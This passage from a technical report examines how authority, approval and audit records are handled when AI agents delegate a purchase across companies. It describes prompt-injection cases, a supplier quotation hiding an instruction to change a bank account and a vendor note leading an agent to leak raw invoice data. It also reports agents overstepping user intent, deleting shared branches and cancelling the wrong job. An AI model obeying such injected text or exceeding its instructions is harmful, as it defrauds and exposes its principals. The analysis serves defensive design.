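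Even perfect attenuation doesn't protect a budget. Suppose the assistant starts two sub-agents to approach different suppliers and gives each the full €5,000 limit. Each limit is within the assistant's own, so both satisfy the rule. Each sub-agent then places an order for €4,000. Both orders pass, and the manufacturer owes €8,000. The rule compares one action at a time with a limit, whereas Alice meant to limit the sum of all the orders:

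x₁ + x₂ + … ≤ €5,000

The assistant could divide the money in advance and give each sub-agent €2,500. Their total spending could then never exceed €5,000, and a supplier could check a sub-agent's limit without contacting anyone. But neither sub-agent could accept an offer of €4,000, even if the other spent nothing.

Shared budget accounting avoids this waste. The manufacturer keeps a ledger of the amount remaining, which starts at €5,000. Before a sub-agent commits to a price, it must reserve that sum. The ledger checks that enough remains and subtracts the sum in one indivisible step. After the first sub-agent reserves €4,000, only €1,000 is left, so the second sub-agent's reservation fails. If checking and subtracting were separate steps, two simultaneous requests could both pass the check before either sum was subtracted. Blackburn and colleagues give a very similar example, in which two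 $4,000 proposals arrive when $5,000 of an agent's monthly limit remains.

The ledger also has to handle orders that fail. It can release a reservation when a supplier cancels, but a payment service that doesn't reply may or may not have moved the money. Blackburn and colleagues treat this outcome as unknown and require the system to find out what happened before it submits the payment again, because the manufacturer could otherwise pay twice.

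This works only if nobody can spend without a reservation. The payment service belongs to another company, so that company would have to agree to refuse payments that lack one. A credential that a supplier checks on its own can't replace the ledger, because the supplier can't know what another supplier has just accepted.

### DPoP, Rich Authorization Requests and Transaction Tokens

Three additions to OAuth deal with narrower weaknesses in the tokens above. An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. One addition, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), ties the token to a cryptographic key. The sub-agent creates a key pair and sends the public key when it requests a token, and the server puts a fingerprint of that key in the token. The sub-agent then signs a short proof with the private key each time it uses the token, so a thief who copies only the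 token can't use it. Blackburn and colleagues note that DPoP doesn't stop malicious code already running inside the legitimate agent, because that code can use the key too.

Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) address what a token permits. The scope "orders:create" in Alice's token contains neither the €5,000 limit nor the number of bearings. With RAR, the application can request, and the server can grant, a structured description such as this one:

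```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "purchase_order",
  "item": "bearing",
  "max_quantity": 400,
  "max_total": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "5000.00" }
}]
```

A service can check an order against these fields automatically, provided it interprets "purchase_order" as the manufacturer does. Somebody must also turn Alice's spoken instruction into the fields. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a separate paper from South's OpenID white paper, that a language model could draft such rules for the user to correct and approve. They leave testing how reliably models do this to future work. Reliability matters because every later check would enforce a mistranslated limit as though Alice had set it.

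Transaction tokens protect a request as it passes through many programs inside one company. If the order system forwarded Alice's access token to the stock service, the accounts service and others, any of them could misuse it. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) specifies that the entry point exchanges the access token for a signed transaction token that lasts minutes or less. This token contains the identity of the user or program, the purpose, and details of the original request that should stay constant. If those details include the quantity, a compromised stock service can't change 400 bearings to 4,000 without invalidating the signature.

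A transaction token is valid only in the trust domain that issued it, so it could help with Alice's first two hops but not with the sub-agent's request to the supplier. Another IETF specification, on identity chaining, covers requests between organisations. The manufacturer's authorisation server issues a signed token, which the supplier's authorisation server accepts in exchange for a token of its own.

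DPoP and RAR have been published IETF standards since 2023. Transaction Tokens are still a draft. By late August 2026 the working group had reached consensus on the text, which it plans to submit to the IETF's approving body in December. *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026) reports that this body had approved identity chaining by June, and that both drafts have been demonstrated live in public. The demonstration shows that a developer can build them, but not how they perform under real traffic. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extension of Transaction Tokens for AI agents, but it is still an individual draft.

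### Proposals for longer chains

With token exchange, the supplier depends on authorisation servers for everything it learns about the chain. Several proposals would instead give the supplier signed evidence to examine. In South and colleagues' authenticated delegation framework, the user signs a token that authorises a specific agent. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes Human Delegation Provenance, a single token that gains a signed entry whenever an agent passes the task on. Blackburn and colleagues describe the Authority Protocol, which issues a single-use credential for each exact payment. They also summarise Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which expresses a user's authorisation as signed mandates.

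| Proposal | Who signs what | What a verifier can check offline | Implementation and measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated delegation | The identity provider signs Alice's ID token, and Alice signs the delegation token | With the right public keys, the signatures, the expiry time and whether the tokens belong together | A framework, with several details left to future work |
| Human Delegation Provenance | The issuer's key signs Alice's authorisation and every later entry | The whole recorded chain, its expiry time and its session | Public software kit; speed figures without a described test |
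| Authority Protocol | ChainIT's keys sign credentials, and the agent's temporary key signs requests | Signatures, and revocation status if the stored copy is recent enough | An architecture paper with no measurements |
| AP2 mandates | The user signs a mandate for the transaction | Whether the transaction matches the mandate | Blackburn and colleagues give no performance figures |

Authenticated delegation provides the most direct evidence that Alice granted the authority, since nobody else can produce her signature without her key. Her delegation token contains fingerprints of her own ID token and of one that describes the agent, so a thief can't attach it to a different agent. The delegation token can also include limits, an expiry time, and an address where services can report what the agent did. However, every buyer would need a signing key, and the supplier would have to trust the manufacturer's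 identity provider. The three tokens cover one user and one agent. A sub-agent would need either another token from Alice, who may be unavailable, or a rule that allows the assistant to sign one.

Human Delegation Provenance handles longer chains. The first signature covers Alice's identity, her instruction and any limits on tools or the number of hops. Each later signature covers the new entry and everything before it, so removing or altering an entry invalidates the entries that follow. A verifier needs the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the current time, and doesn't have to contact a server.

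The weak point in version 0.1 is that the issuer's key signs every entry. Dalugoda acknowledges that a signature therefore shows that the issuer recorded a hop, not that the agent produced it. Every agent must either ask the issuer to sign or hold a copy of the issuer's private key, and an agent with a copy could forge the whole chain. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in version 0.2.

The token also records Alice's limits only once, at the start. Each entry contains the agent's identifier, the time and a summary of its intended action, but no limits. If the assistant lowered the sub-agent's budget to €4,500, the supplier would find no enforceable record of the change. The protocol leaves enforcement of Alice's original limits to other software.

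Dalugoda reports that checking a chain of ten hops takes less than two milliseconds. He doesn't describe a test, but the figure is plausible because ten hops plus the original authorisation need eleven signature checks, and he cites less than 0.1 milliseconds for each. Checking time is therefore unlikely to decide whether companies adopt the protocol.

The Authority Protocol relies much more on live systems. An organisation's master record lists who may do what, and a permanent entry records each grant of authority to an agent. When the agent proposes a payment, the system computes a fingerprint of the payment's exact details, including the payee, amount and destination account. It then checks the agent's authority, reserves the money and issues a credential valid only for that fingerprint. The connection to the payment network recomputes the fingerprint before submitting the payment. If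 anyone has changed the destination account in the meantime, the fingerprints won't match and the payment stops.

This is the only one of the four with a built-in budget ledger, but adopters would have to trust ChainIT's keys and status service. The authors are all executives of the company, and they describe a design but report no results from its use. In their main example, an agent may spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month but may not delegate further, so under that grant Alice's assistant could not have passed its spending authority to a sub-agent. A grant can include a different rule on redelegation, but the authors don't test one in this example.

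AP2 mandates are most useful at the fourth hop. A hash, a short fingerprint of the data, links the mandate to the contents of the transaction. A payment service that received a request for €6,200 with a mandate for €5,000 could detect the mismatch and refuse. However, a valid mandate may already have been used. Blackburn and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues that adds single-use enforcement to AP2, because simultaneous requests could otherwise replay a mandate or apply it in the wrong context. Like the shared budget, single use requires a record that must be checked for every payment.

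### Revoking authority partway down the chain

Suppose the assistant obtains a token at 9:00, and at 9:30 the sub-agent exchanges it for a token valid for an hour. At 9:40 the manufacturer's security team discovers that an attacker controls the assistant and revokes the assistant's token. The sub-agent's token may keep working until 10:30. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange is a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one. A server can pass on a revocation, but the standard doesn't require it to.

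The delay could be even longer if the sub-agent exchanges its token again at 10:29, because the server might grant another hour. Short lifetimes firmly limit the delay only if no new token can outlast the one it came from. Tulshibagwale and colleagues don't require this. Their token service must reject an expired token, but it may issue a transaction token that outlives the token presented for it. They rely instead on transaction tokens lasting only minutes.

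The payment service can instead check with the issuer that a token is still valid each time someone presents it. This catches a revocation immediately, but payments then depend on a connection to the manufacturer's server. Blackburn and colleagues propose a compromise in which the payment service keeps a signed copy of the revocation status and accepts it up to a maximum age. If that age is ten minutes, a revoked agent can continue for up to ten minutes. High-risk payments, such as those to a new payee, always require a live check.

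Dalugoda rejects a revocation registry because it would end offline verification. A token in his protocol works in its own session until it expires, by default after 24 hours, although he recommends minutes where security matters more. He contrasts this with a rival draft, the Intent Provenance Protocol, in which agents check a central registry before every action. The registry is the safer choice for Alice's order, because her agents are online anyway and an attacker could do a lot with a purchasing agent in 24 hours.

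A company also needs to be able to revoke only the affected part of the chain. If an attacker controls one of two sub-agents, the manufacturer wants to stop that sub-agent and anything it started, while the other continues. Services are not allowed to use the nested actor entries to decide on access, so the authorisation server has to keep its own record of which token came from which and cancel the affected ones. At the third hop, the supplier's server would have to do the same for any token it had issued based on the manufacturer's. Cancelling tokens does not recover money that the payment service has already moved.

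### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a credential. Suppose the supplier's agent sends Alice's sub-agent a quotation containing a hidden instruction to change the bank account on file for another supplier. The supplier can't edit the manufacturer's records, but the sub-agent can, because somebody gave it broad access so that it could look up approved suppliers. If it follows the instruction, the records system receives a valid token, proof of the correct key and a delegation chain that leads back to Alice.

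Every check on the credential passes, but the chain is misleading evidence that Alice was behind the change. Signing more of the chain doesn't solve this. Dalugoda concedes that his protocol can't detect when an injected instruction leads a legitimate agent to record a genuine entry with a misleading summary.

The payment service can also be a confused deputy. It may have standing permission to debit the manufacturer's account. If it checks only that permission when the supplier's agent requests €6,200, the supplier can take the manufacturer's money simply by asking. To prevent this, the service must require authority from Alice for this payee and this amount, which a signed mandate or a credential for one exact payment can supply. The supplier's agent then needs only permission to collect that payment, not Alice's purchasing authority.

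The sub-agent is harder to protect because it has to read what suppliers send. The manufacturer can give it read-only access to supplier records and a separate token for each task, so that a token for buying bearings can't be used to change a bank account. South and colleagues recommend building on fixed rules about resources, because these still apply when someone has deceived the model. But such rules can't prevent misuse within the limits. A deceived sub-agent could pay €4,900 for bearings worth €3,000 without breaking any limit Alice had set.

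## What human approval can and cannot establish

The manufacturer could guard against an overpriced quotation by making the sub-agent ask Alice before it pays. The payment would then have her recorded approval, but how much that proves depends on what the request showed her and whether she read it.

### Goals, scopes, plans and single actions

Alice can approve the purchase at four levels of detail.

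| Level | What Alice approves | What the record shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Reorder the bearings" | She wanted bearings | Quantity, price, supplier and method |
| Scope | Up to 400 bearings for at most €5,000 | The limits she accepted | Whether she would have chosen this supplier or price |
| Plan | Get three quotations, take the cheapest, pay on delivery | The method she accepted | The final terms, which nobody knew yet |
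| Single action | Pay €4,720 to a named supplier | She accepted this payment | How the agent arrived at it |

A person's stated goal is weak evidence that they approved a particular action, because an agent can pursue the goal by means the person never considered. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's log of incidents with its programming agent. One user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

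Google's payment protocol, AP2, records two levels of approval separately, as South explains. An intent mandate contains the user's general instruction, and a cart mandate records approval of one specific purchase. However, if the user authorised the task in advance, the agent may generate the cart mandate itself when the purchase meets the conditions of the intent mandate. An investigator therefore has to check whether Alice approved the cart herself or the agent approved it for her.

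Approving a single action is more precise, but the action may look harmless when the whole task is not. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user may agree without knowing that doing so breaks the original restriction.

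In one study, 80 volunteers each used one of four interfaces to make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Participants who saw a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the original instruction and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. The fourth interface contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant earlier steps to the pending action, and its users approved 24.2%. The difference between the last two interfaces could be due to chance, so the study provides stronger support for showing more information than for any particular layout.

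### Asking for approval on another device

Alice may be in a meeting when the sub-agent needs an answer. Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID Foundation standard, lets an agent request approval out of band, which means through a separate channel such as an app on her phone. Following South's account, a request could run like this:

1. The best offer is €5,300, which is above the sub-agent's limit. The sub-agent sends the manufacturer's authorisation server a request that identifies Alice and the permission it needs. It includes a "binding message" describing the action, such as "Pay €5,300 for 400 bearings, order 7731".
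2. The server sends a notification with this message to Alice's phone.
3. The sub-agent continues with any work that doesn't depend on the answer.
4. Alice proves her identity on the phone, reads the message, and approves or refuses.
5. The server makes the decision available in one of three ways. In poll mode, the sub-agent checks for it at intervals. In ping mode, the server notifies the sub-agent that a decision is ready to collect. In push mode, the server sends the full result.
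6. If Alice approved, the sub-agent receives a token for the larger sum and completes the purchase.

The server's log can then show that someone who authenticated as Alice approved this message at a certain time. But the message came from the agent, and a hijacked sub-agent could describe an order for bearings while requesting permission to change a bank account.

The server can reduce this risk by writing the message itself from the structured permission it is about to grant. Hossain and colleagues' interface similarly takes the tool, file and recipient from a trusted recorder instead of the agent's description. The system checks again if any of these change after the review.

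### Elicitation and passwords

MCP has a feature called elicitation, which lets a server request information from the user in the middle of a task. A supplier's server might use it to ask which delivery date Alice prefers, but it could also ask for her password to the payment service. According to *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sharing a password this way would let the agent impersonate the user. The MCP specification warns against using elicitation for sensitive information.

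An extension called URL mode handles such requests by sending the user to a trusted web page in her browser. South explains that this keeps passwords and payment details out of the MCP client. Ideally, the page belongs to the payment service, where Alice can log in and grant limited access through OAuth. She still has to notice if the link leads to a convincing imitation of that page.

### A thousand prompts a day

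Suppose Alice gives her agents 25 tasks a day, each task needs 40 tool calls, and every call needs her approval:

25 × 40 = 1,000 prompts

1,000 × 5 seconds = 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes

Five seconds per decision is optimistic. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the shortest prompt and 33.2 seconds with the interface that led to the fewest unsafe approvals. At those speeds, 1,000 prompts would take about 4.5 and 9.2 hours, respectively. Alice would probably be faster with routine orders than the volunteers were with unfamiliar scenarios, but she still couldn't review a thousand requests properly and do her job.

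People whose agents ask for approval too often start to approve requests without reading them, which is known as consent fatigue. NIST compares it to an attack on login systems in which a criminal sends repeated notifications to a victim's phone until the victim accepts one.

NIST argues that this defeats the purpose of asking. Companies want approvals partly for non-repudiation, which means a person can't credibly deny having authorised something. If Alice clicks "allow" every time, her employer collects 1,000 records of consent a day, but none is good evidence that she considered the payment she was approving.

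### How carefully people review prompts

NIST offers no measurements, but several studies from 2026 do, mostly of programmers. Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts, and later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone don't show carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe.

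The company also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with consent fatigue.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the experiment to justify replacing most prompts with its own automated reviewer. That reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

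People describe their own habits more favourably. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete data or to gain higher privileges, so people may still pay some attention to the requests that matter most.

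Some users turn approval prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them the user had enabled automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits any code the script contains. The paper's figures can't show how often approval fails, because they come from reported problems.

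People also approve too much for reasons other than fatigue. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. The 34 participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40.3% of those seven, although 18 prompts are unlikely to cause much fatigue. Some may have welcomed the extra help, since 30 of the 34 agreed to an airport call that the task had not requested. Such an approval shows that the person accepted the agent's suggestion when it appeared, but not that the original instruction included it.

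### Asking less often

One answer to consent fatigue is to have users approve a whole plan before the agent starts. NIST mentions such "flight plans" as a way to reduce prompts. Anthropic's data offer some support for this approach. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people do read plans. However, they may reject a plan because they want better work rather than because they see a danger.

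Plans weaken least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access it needs for its current task. If approving the plan also grants all the permissions in it, the sub-agent can make payments while it is still collecting quotations. The plan also stops being evidence of Alice's intent once the sub-agent departs from it. If the cheapest supplier is out of stock, the sub-agent has to ask her again or continue without her approval.

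Another option is to ask for approval only for high-impact actions. South describes a system that permits routine actions automatically and uses CIBA when a request is unusual or risky. Alice can then focus on the €5,000 payment. But the agent keeps standing access to everything below the threshold, and the only evidence that she wanted those smaller actions is her original instruction. The threshold can also miss actions that are harmful only in combination. In the invoice example, creating report.csv would probably not have triggered an approval request.

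It is hard to judge whether an earlier instruction covers a later action, even for software designed to do so. Anthropic's automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that the company examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent.

A standing policy lets a person set rules once for many future tasks. In Yan's study, one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. The share of overreaching actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve each action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants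 had personally approved 133. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but total time did not fall reliably once Yan included the time spent setting the rules.

The result is preliminary because Yan assigned some later participants to the standing-rules group without randomisation, and a session of about 11 minutes can't show how rules work over months. The result still shows that writing a rule doesn't make people more careful when the agent asks for approval.

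A standing policy leaves access open between tasks, and it is the least direct evidence of intent. It may show only that an administrator accepted a category of purchases in March, before Alice knew she needed bearings. Salerno and colleagues also advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. They want systems to distinguish between a user refusing one action and ruling out an approach. If Alice refuses to pay €5,300, the sub-agent needs to know whether to negotiate or find another supplier.

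For an order like Alice's, two approvals would probably be better evidence than 40. She could set limits at the start that software enforces, then approve the purchase once the sub-agent knows the supplier and price. The second request should show her original limits beside the exact payment.

### Agents that serve several people

South gives the example of a chief financial officer who has an agent answer questions in a group chat. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, and it may disclose the figures to colleagues who are not allowed to see them. A safe rule would restrict the agent to information that everyone in the chat may see. If Pᵢ is the set of information open to person i, and the chat has n members, the agent may reveal only:

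P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

This protects the salaries but can make the agent much less useful. If a temporary worker joins the purchasing department's chat, the buyers' assistant may no longer be able to discuss supplier prices there. Existing access-control systems can express such rules, but South warns that they become complex, and agents have no standard way to find the overlap in permissions.

Shared agents also complicate approval. Suppose the department's assistant asks in the chat whether it may pay €5,300. A colleague could click "yes" before Alice does, even though only she may approve that sum. The system should therefore send the request to someone with the necessary authority and record which person answered, since an entry under "the purchasing team" does not identify who approved the payment.

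### Agents that continue without the approver

Some tasks outlast the session in which someone approved them. South describes an agent that spends days or weeks arranging equipment, accounts and benefits for a new employee. A token tied to one person's login session would expire before the work was finished, so the agent needs a lasting identity and delegated authority of its own. If a request exceeds what the policy allows, such as an unusually large signing bonus, the agent can use CIBA to ask the appropriate manager while the rest of the work continues.

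An attacker who takes over such an agent could also misuse it for weeks. South suggests limiting how many times a credential can be used as well as how long it lasts. If a credential permits three orders, an attacker can place at most three bad ones, even if the manufacturer is slow to revoke the credential.

An approval can also become outdated. Suppose Alice approves monthly bearing orders in March and moves to another department in June. In July, the manufacturer still has a genuine record of her consent, but she no longer has the authority to buy bearings and may not know that the factory now needs a different size. Before each order, the authorisation server should check that the approver still has authority. If she doesn't, it should ask her successor for approval and keep both approvals with their dates.

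## How agent activity is recorded in a common format

An investigator who has Alice's approval on file still has to find the payment it covered, and the evidence is spread over three companies' logs. The manufacturer's log might contain "order 7731, supplier contacted", the supplier's "quotation accepted" and the payment service's "debit, €6,200". Even if each entry is accurate, connecting them requires a shared vocabulary, so that one search finds the same kind of event in all three logs, and shared identifiers, so that the investigator can match the debit to this order rather than another from the same minute.

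Even products that follow the same standard can record the same activity under different names. OpenTelemetry, the most widely supported standard for telemetry, uses "gen_ai.provider.name" for the company that supplies a model. Cloudflare's *OpenTelemetry*, the documentation for its AI gateway, lists "gen_ai.model.provider" instead, so a search for the official name would miss every request that passed through that gateway. Sentry's *AI agent observability*, a guide from a company that sells error monitoring, labels every model call "gen_ai.request", whereas the standard lists separate operations such as "chat" and "text_completion". A translation table can fix such differences, but it can't supply an identifier that nobody recorded.

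### How OpenTelemetry follows a task

OpenTelemetry is a collection of open-source software and rules for producing and moving telemetry. Before AI agents became common, engineers used it mainly to find the slow or broken step in a website that depends on dozens of services. In May 2026 it reached graduated status, the highest maturity level at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body that hosts such projects (Datadog, 2026).

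The basic units are the trace, which is the linked record of one task, and the span, which is the record of one operation within it. For Alice's assistant, the process works like this:

1. **Instrumentation.** A developer adds code that reports the assistant's operations as they happen. A library often does most of this. Greptime (2026), a database company, shows a single line that instruments OpenAI's Python software.
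2. **Spans.** When an operation starts, the library creates a span with a name, a start time, a 16-character ID and a set of attributes, such as the model in use. It adds the end time and the outcome when the operation finishes.
3. **Parent links.** If one operation happens inside another, its span stores the outer span's ID. Every span in the task also has the same 32-character trace ID, so software can rebuild the task as a tree.
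4. **Context.** When the assistant calls a program on another machine, it sends the trace ID and its current span ID with the request. A World Wide Web Consortium standard, Trace Context, defines a header called "traceparent" for this. The receiving program attaches its own spans to the same tree.
5. **Collection.** Programs send their spans to a collector. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) describes one that receives spans, converts different AI naming schemes into one, removes sensitive content and passes on the rest.
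6. **Storage.** A database groups the spans by trace ID, and an engineer searches them.

When no library exists, the first step takes more than one line of code. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), developers have to find where to attach the code in an agent framework, match the framework's operations to the standard names, test the result and repeat the work whenever the framework changes. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this. A tool called Weaver checks the telemetry against the standard, and engineers review the plan and the code. Weaver can catch a wrong field name, but a span with correct names can still contain false values.

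The fourth step is the fragile one, because every program on the path has to pass the context on.

### Names for model calls, agents and tools

Ordinary monitoring might record Alice's whole request as one successful web request. In Sentry's example, a request recorded as succeeding in 4.2 seconds included five model calls. In the third, the model chose the wrong tool and received outdated information. OpenTelemetry's generative-AI conventions define standard names for these inner operations.

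OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the name of a model call's span as the operation followed by the model, as in "chat gpt-4". The span's attributes can include the requested model, the model that responded, and token counts. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The conventions have separate counts for input, output and cached tokens, mostly because providers charge different rates for them.

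OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds operations for creating an agent, invoking one and running a tool. An agent span can carry the agent's name, version and ID, and the conversation ID. The conventions define the agent ID only as "the unique identifier of the GenAI agent", which could mean the product, the deployment or the running instance, so the manufacturer and the supplier could fill in the same field differently.

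Later additions cover MCP operations and workflows, in which a program coordinates several steps or agents. According to Greptime's version history, the MCP conventions were added in version 1.39 and the workflow operation in version 1.41. The client and server can each produce a span for an MCP call, and the client can pass the trace context along with the call.

These conventions are unfinished. In June 2026, the project moved them into a separate repository so that they could change independently, and that repository had no official release as of 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). *The Two-Ledger Model* (Acharya, 2026), a November paper on tracking the cost of AI agents, still lists their overall status as "Development".

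Because of that status, OpenTelemetry asks libraries built on version 1.36 or earlier of the conventions to keep producing the old names by default, and to produce the newest ones only if a developer switches them on. Two programs can therefore follow the conventions but produce different names. Vendors have adopted the conventions anyway. IDM's *AI Workflows Get New Visibility from Honeycomb* reported, for instance, that Honeycomb built version 1.40.0 into its product.

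OpenInference is a second set of conventions for AI applications that complements OpenTelemetry and covers model calls, retrieved documents and tools. Its spans use the same trace IDs and parent links and can pass through the same collector, but many attribute names differ. For example, the number of input tokens is "llm.token_count.prompt" in OpenInference and "gen_ai.usage.input_tokens" in OpenTelemetry. A company that uses both has to translate one into the other, and Datadog reports that OpenTelemetry's collector gained features for this kind of conversion in May. Tracing an order across companies depends more on both sides keeping the trace ID than on which conventions they use.

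### Alice's order as a trace

The table shows the order as a set of spans, with invented and shortened IDs. Times are in seconds after Alice's request.

| Trace | Span | Parent | Operation | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7c1e | a1 | none | Invoke purchasing assistant | 0.0 | 48.0 |
| 7c1e | a2 | a1 | Model call | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| 7c1e | a3 | a1 | Read stock database through MCP | 2.4 | 2.7 |
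| 7c1e | a4 | a1 | Invoke sub-agent | 3.0 | 47.5 |
| 7c1e | a5 | a4 | Send task to supplier's agent through A2A | 6.5 | 46.5 |
| e93b | b1 | none | Invoke supplier's agent | 6.6 | 46.4 |
| e93b | b2 | b1 | Request payment | 41.0 | 45.9 |
| e93b | c1 | b2 | Debit €6,200 | 41.1 | 45.8 |

An engineer at the manufacturer can follow the parent links from a1 down to a5, but no further. The supplier's agent should have recorded trace 7c1e and parent a5 in span b1. Instead it started a new trace, perhaps because its software ignored the header, a gateway removed it or the supplier doesn't accept trace IDs from outsiders. The payment service kept the context it received, so its debit is correctly linked to the supplier's agent, but not to anything at the manufacturer.

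Spans a5 and b1 start a tenth of a second apart, which suggests that they belong together, but the timing would be weak evidence if the supplier's agent was handling thirty orders at the time. OpenTelemetry also lets a span link to a span in another trace, so the supplier could keep its own trace ID and still record a link to a5, but it would have to choose to add that link.

Acharya proposes falling back on business data. If both companies record order number 7731, an investigator can match their entries without a common trace ID. His system tries the trace context first, then metadata in A2A and MCP messages, then business numbers, and finally a statistical match. It stores the method and confidence level with each result. In his simulation, the system still accounted for more than 99% of costs when no trace context survived. However, the data were synthetic, and a few wrong matches make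 little difference to a cost total, whereas a single wrong match could lead an investigator to blame the wrong agent for Alice's €6,200.

Commercial tools can help within one company. Honeycomb's Agent Timeline combines work that spans several traces into a single view, but it can only show telemetry sent to Honeycomb.

### What a trace leaves out

Even an unbroken trace shows only which operation led to which. Suppose Alice asks the assistant to order bearings and, a minute later, safety gloves. The assistant reads the list of approved suppliers once and uses it for both orders. The trace shows when the assistant read the list, but not which of Alice's two instructions it was following.

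Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, put this formally. Let E be the set of recorded events and D the set of delegations. The relation

R ⊆ D × E

assigns each event to the delegation under which it happened. If nothing in the record depends on R, two different versions of R can produce exactly the same record, and nobody can work out from the record which one is true.

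The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, and the short counterexample given with it fails because its two supposedly different assignments are identical. In a later example that does work, one agent performs five actions in a document store and a chat program, and each action has its own trace. Grouping the actions by time gives one task, grouping them by program gives two, and grouping them by trace gives five.

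Whether this matters depends on how often a single delegation is split across several traces. The median delegation spanned 35 disconnected pieces in one of the paper's synthetic workflows, 55 in another and one in the third. Mishra and Sharad chose the settings to stress ordinary tracing, so these results show that this much splitting can happen, but not how common it is.

Someone investigating Alice's order would want at least five facts that engineers rarely need for finding faults. The table compares these facts with the agent-span fields in OpenTelemetry's conventions as published before the June move.

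| Fact needed | Closest standard field | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising human | None | Alice's identity and her approval |
| Authority in force | None | The €5,000 limit and the token that carried it |
| Policy checked | None | The rule, its version and the result |
| Delegation parent | Parent span ID | The delegation that allowed the call, as opposed to the operation that made it |
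| Data origin | Data source ID | Where the source got the data, and any limits on its use |

Companies can add their own fields, such as the user ID that Cloudflare's gateway accepts as custom metadata. But a user ID may only show who was logged in, and other companies can't interpret a field that one company invented. An extra field also can't fix impersonation, which affects every later log, according to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026).

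Mishra and Sharad argue that a delegation ID alone isn't enough either, because someone still has to decide who may create one, how a sub-agent's delegation relates to its parent's, and what a missing ID means. They propose a gateway between agents and tools that ties each delegation to an authenticated person or service and adds its ID to every event. If the ID is missing, the gateway marks the event as "unbound/unknown", so an investigator can tell a gap in the record from an action that nobody delegated. The gateway can't record actions that bypass it.

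Other proposals add different fields. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes recording every handoff between agents, every policy check result, every policy change, and the path from the source data to the final effect. Pathak and Jain (2026), in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, extend OpenTelemetry spans with the data's classification, sensitivity, legal jurisdiction and history.

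Some breaches show up only in a record of the whole path the data took. In their example, an order agent sends a European customer's personal data to a shipping agent, which forwards it to an analytics agent hosted in the United States. Each transfer looks acceptable on its own, because the first keeps the data in Europe and nothing at the second shows where the data came from.

*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a product that turns OpenTelemetry traces into evidence packages matched to articles of the EU AI Act. Most of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the product. The paper presents an architecture and does not test whether an auditor would accept the packages.

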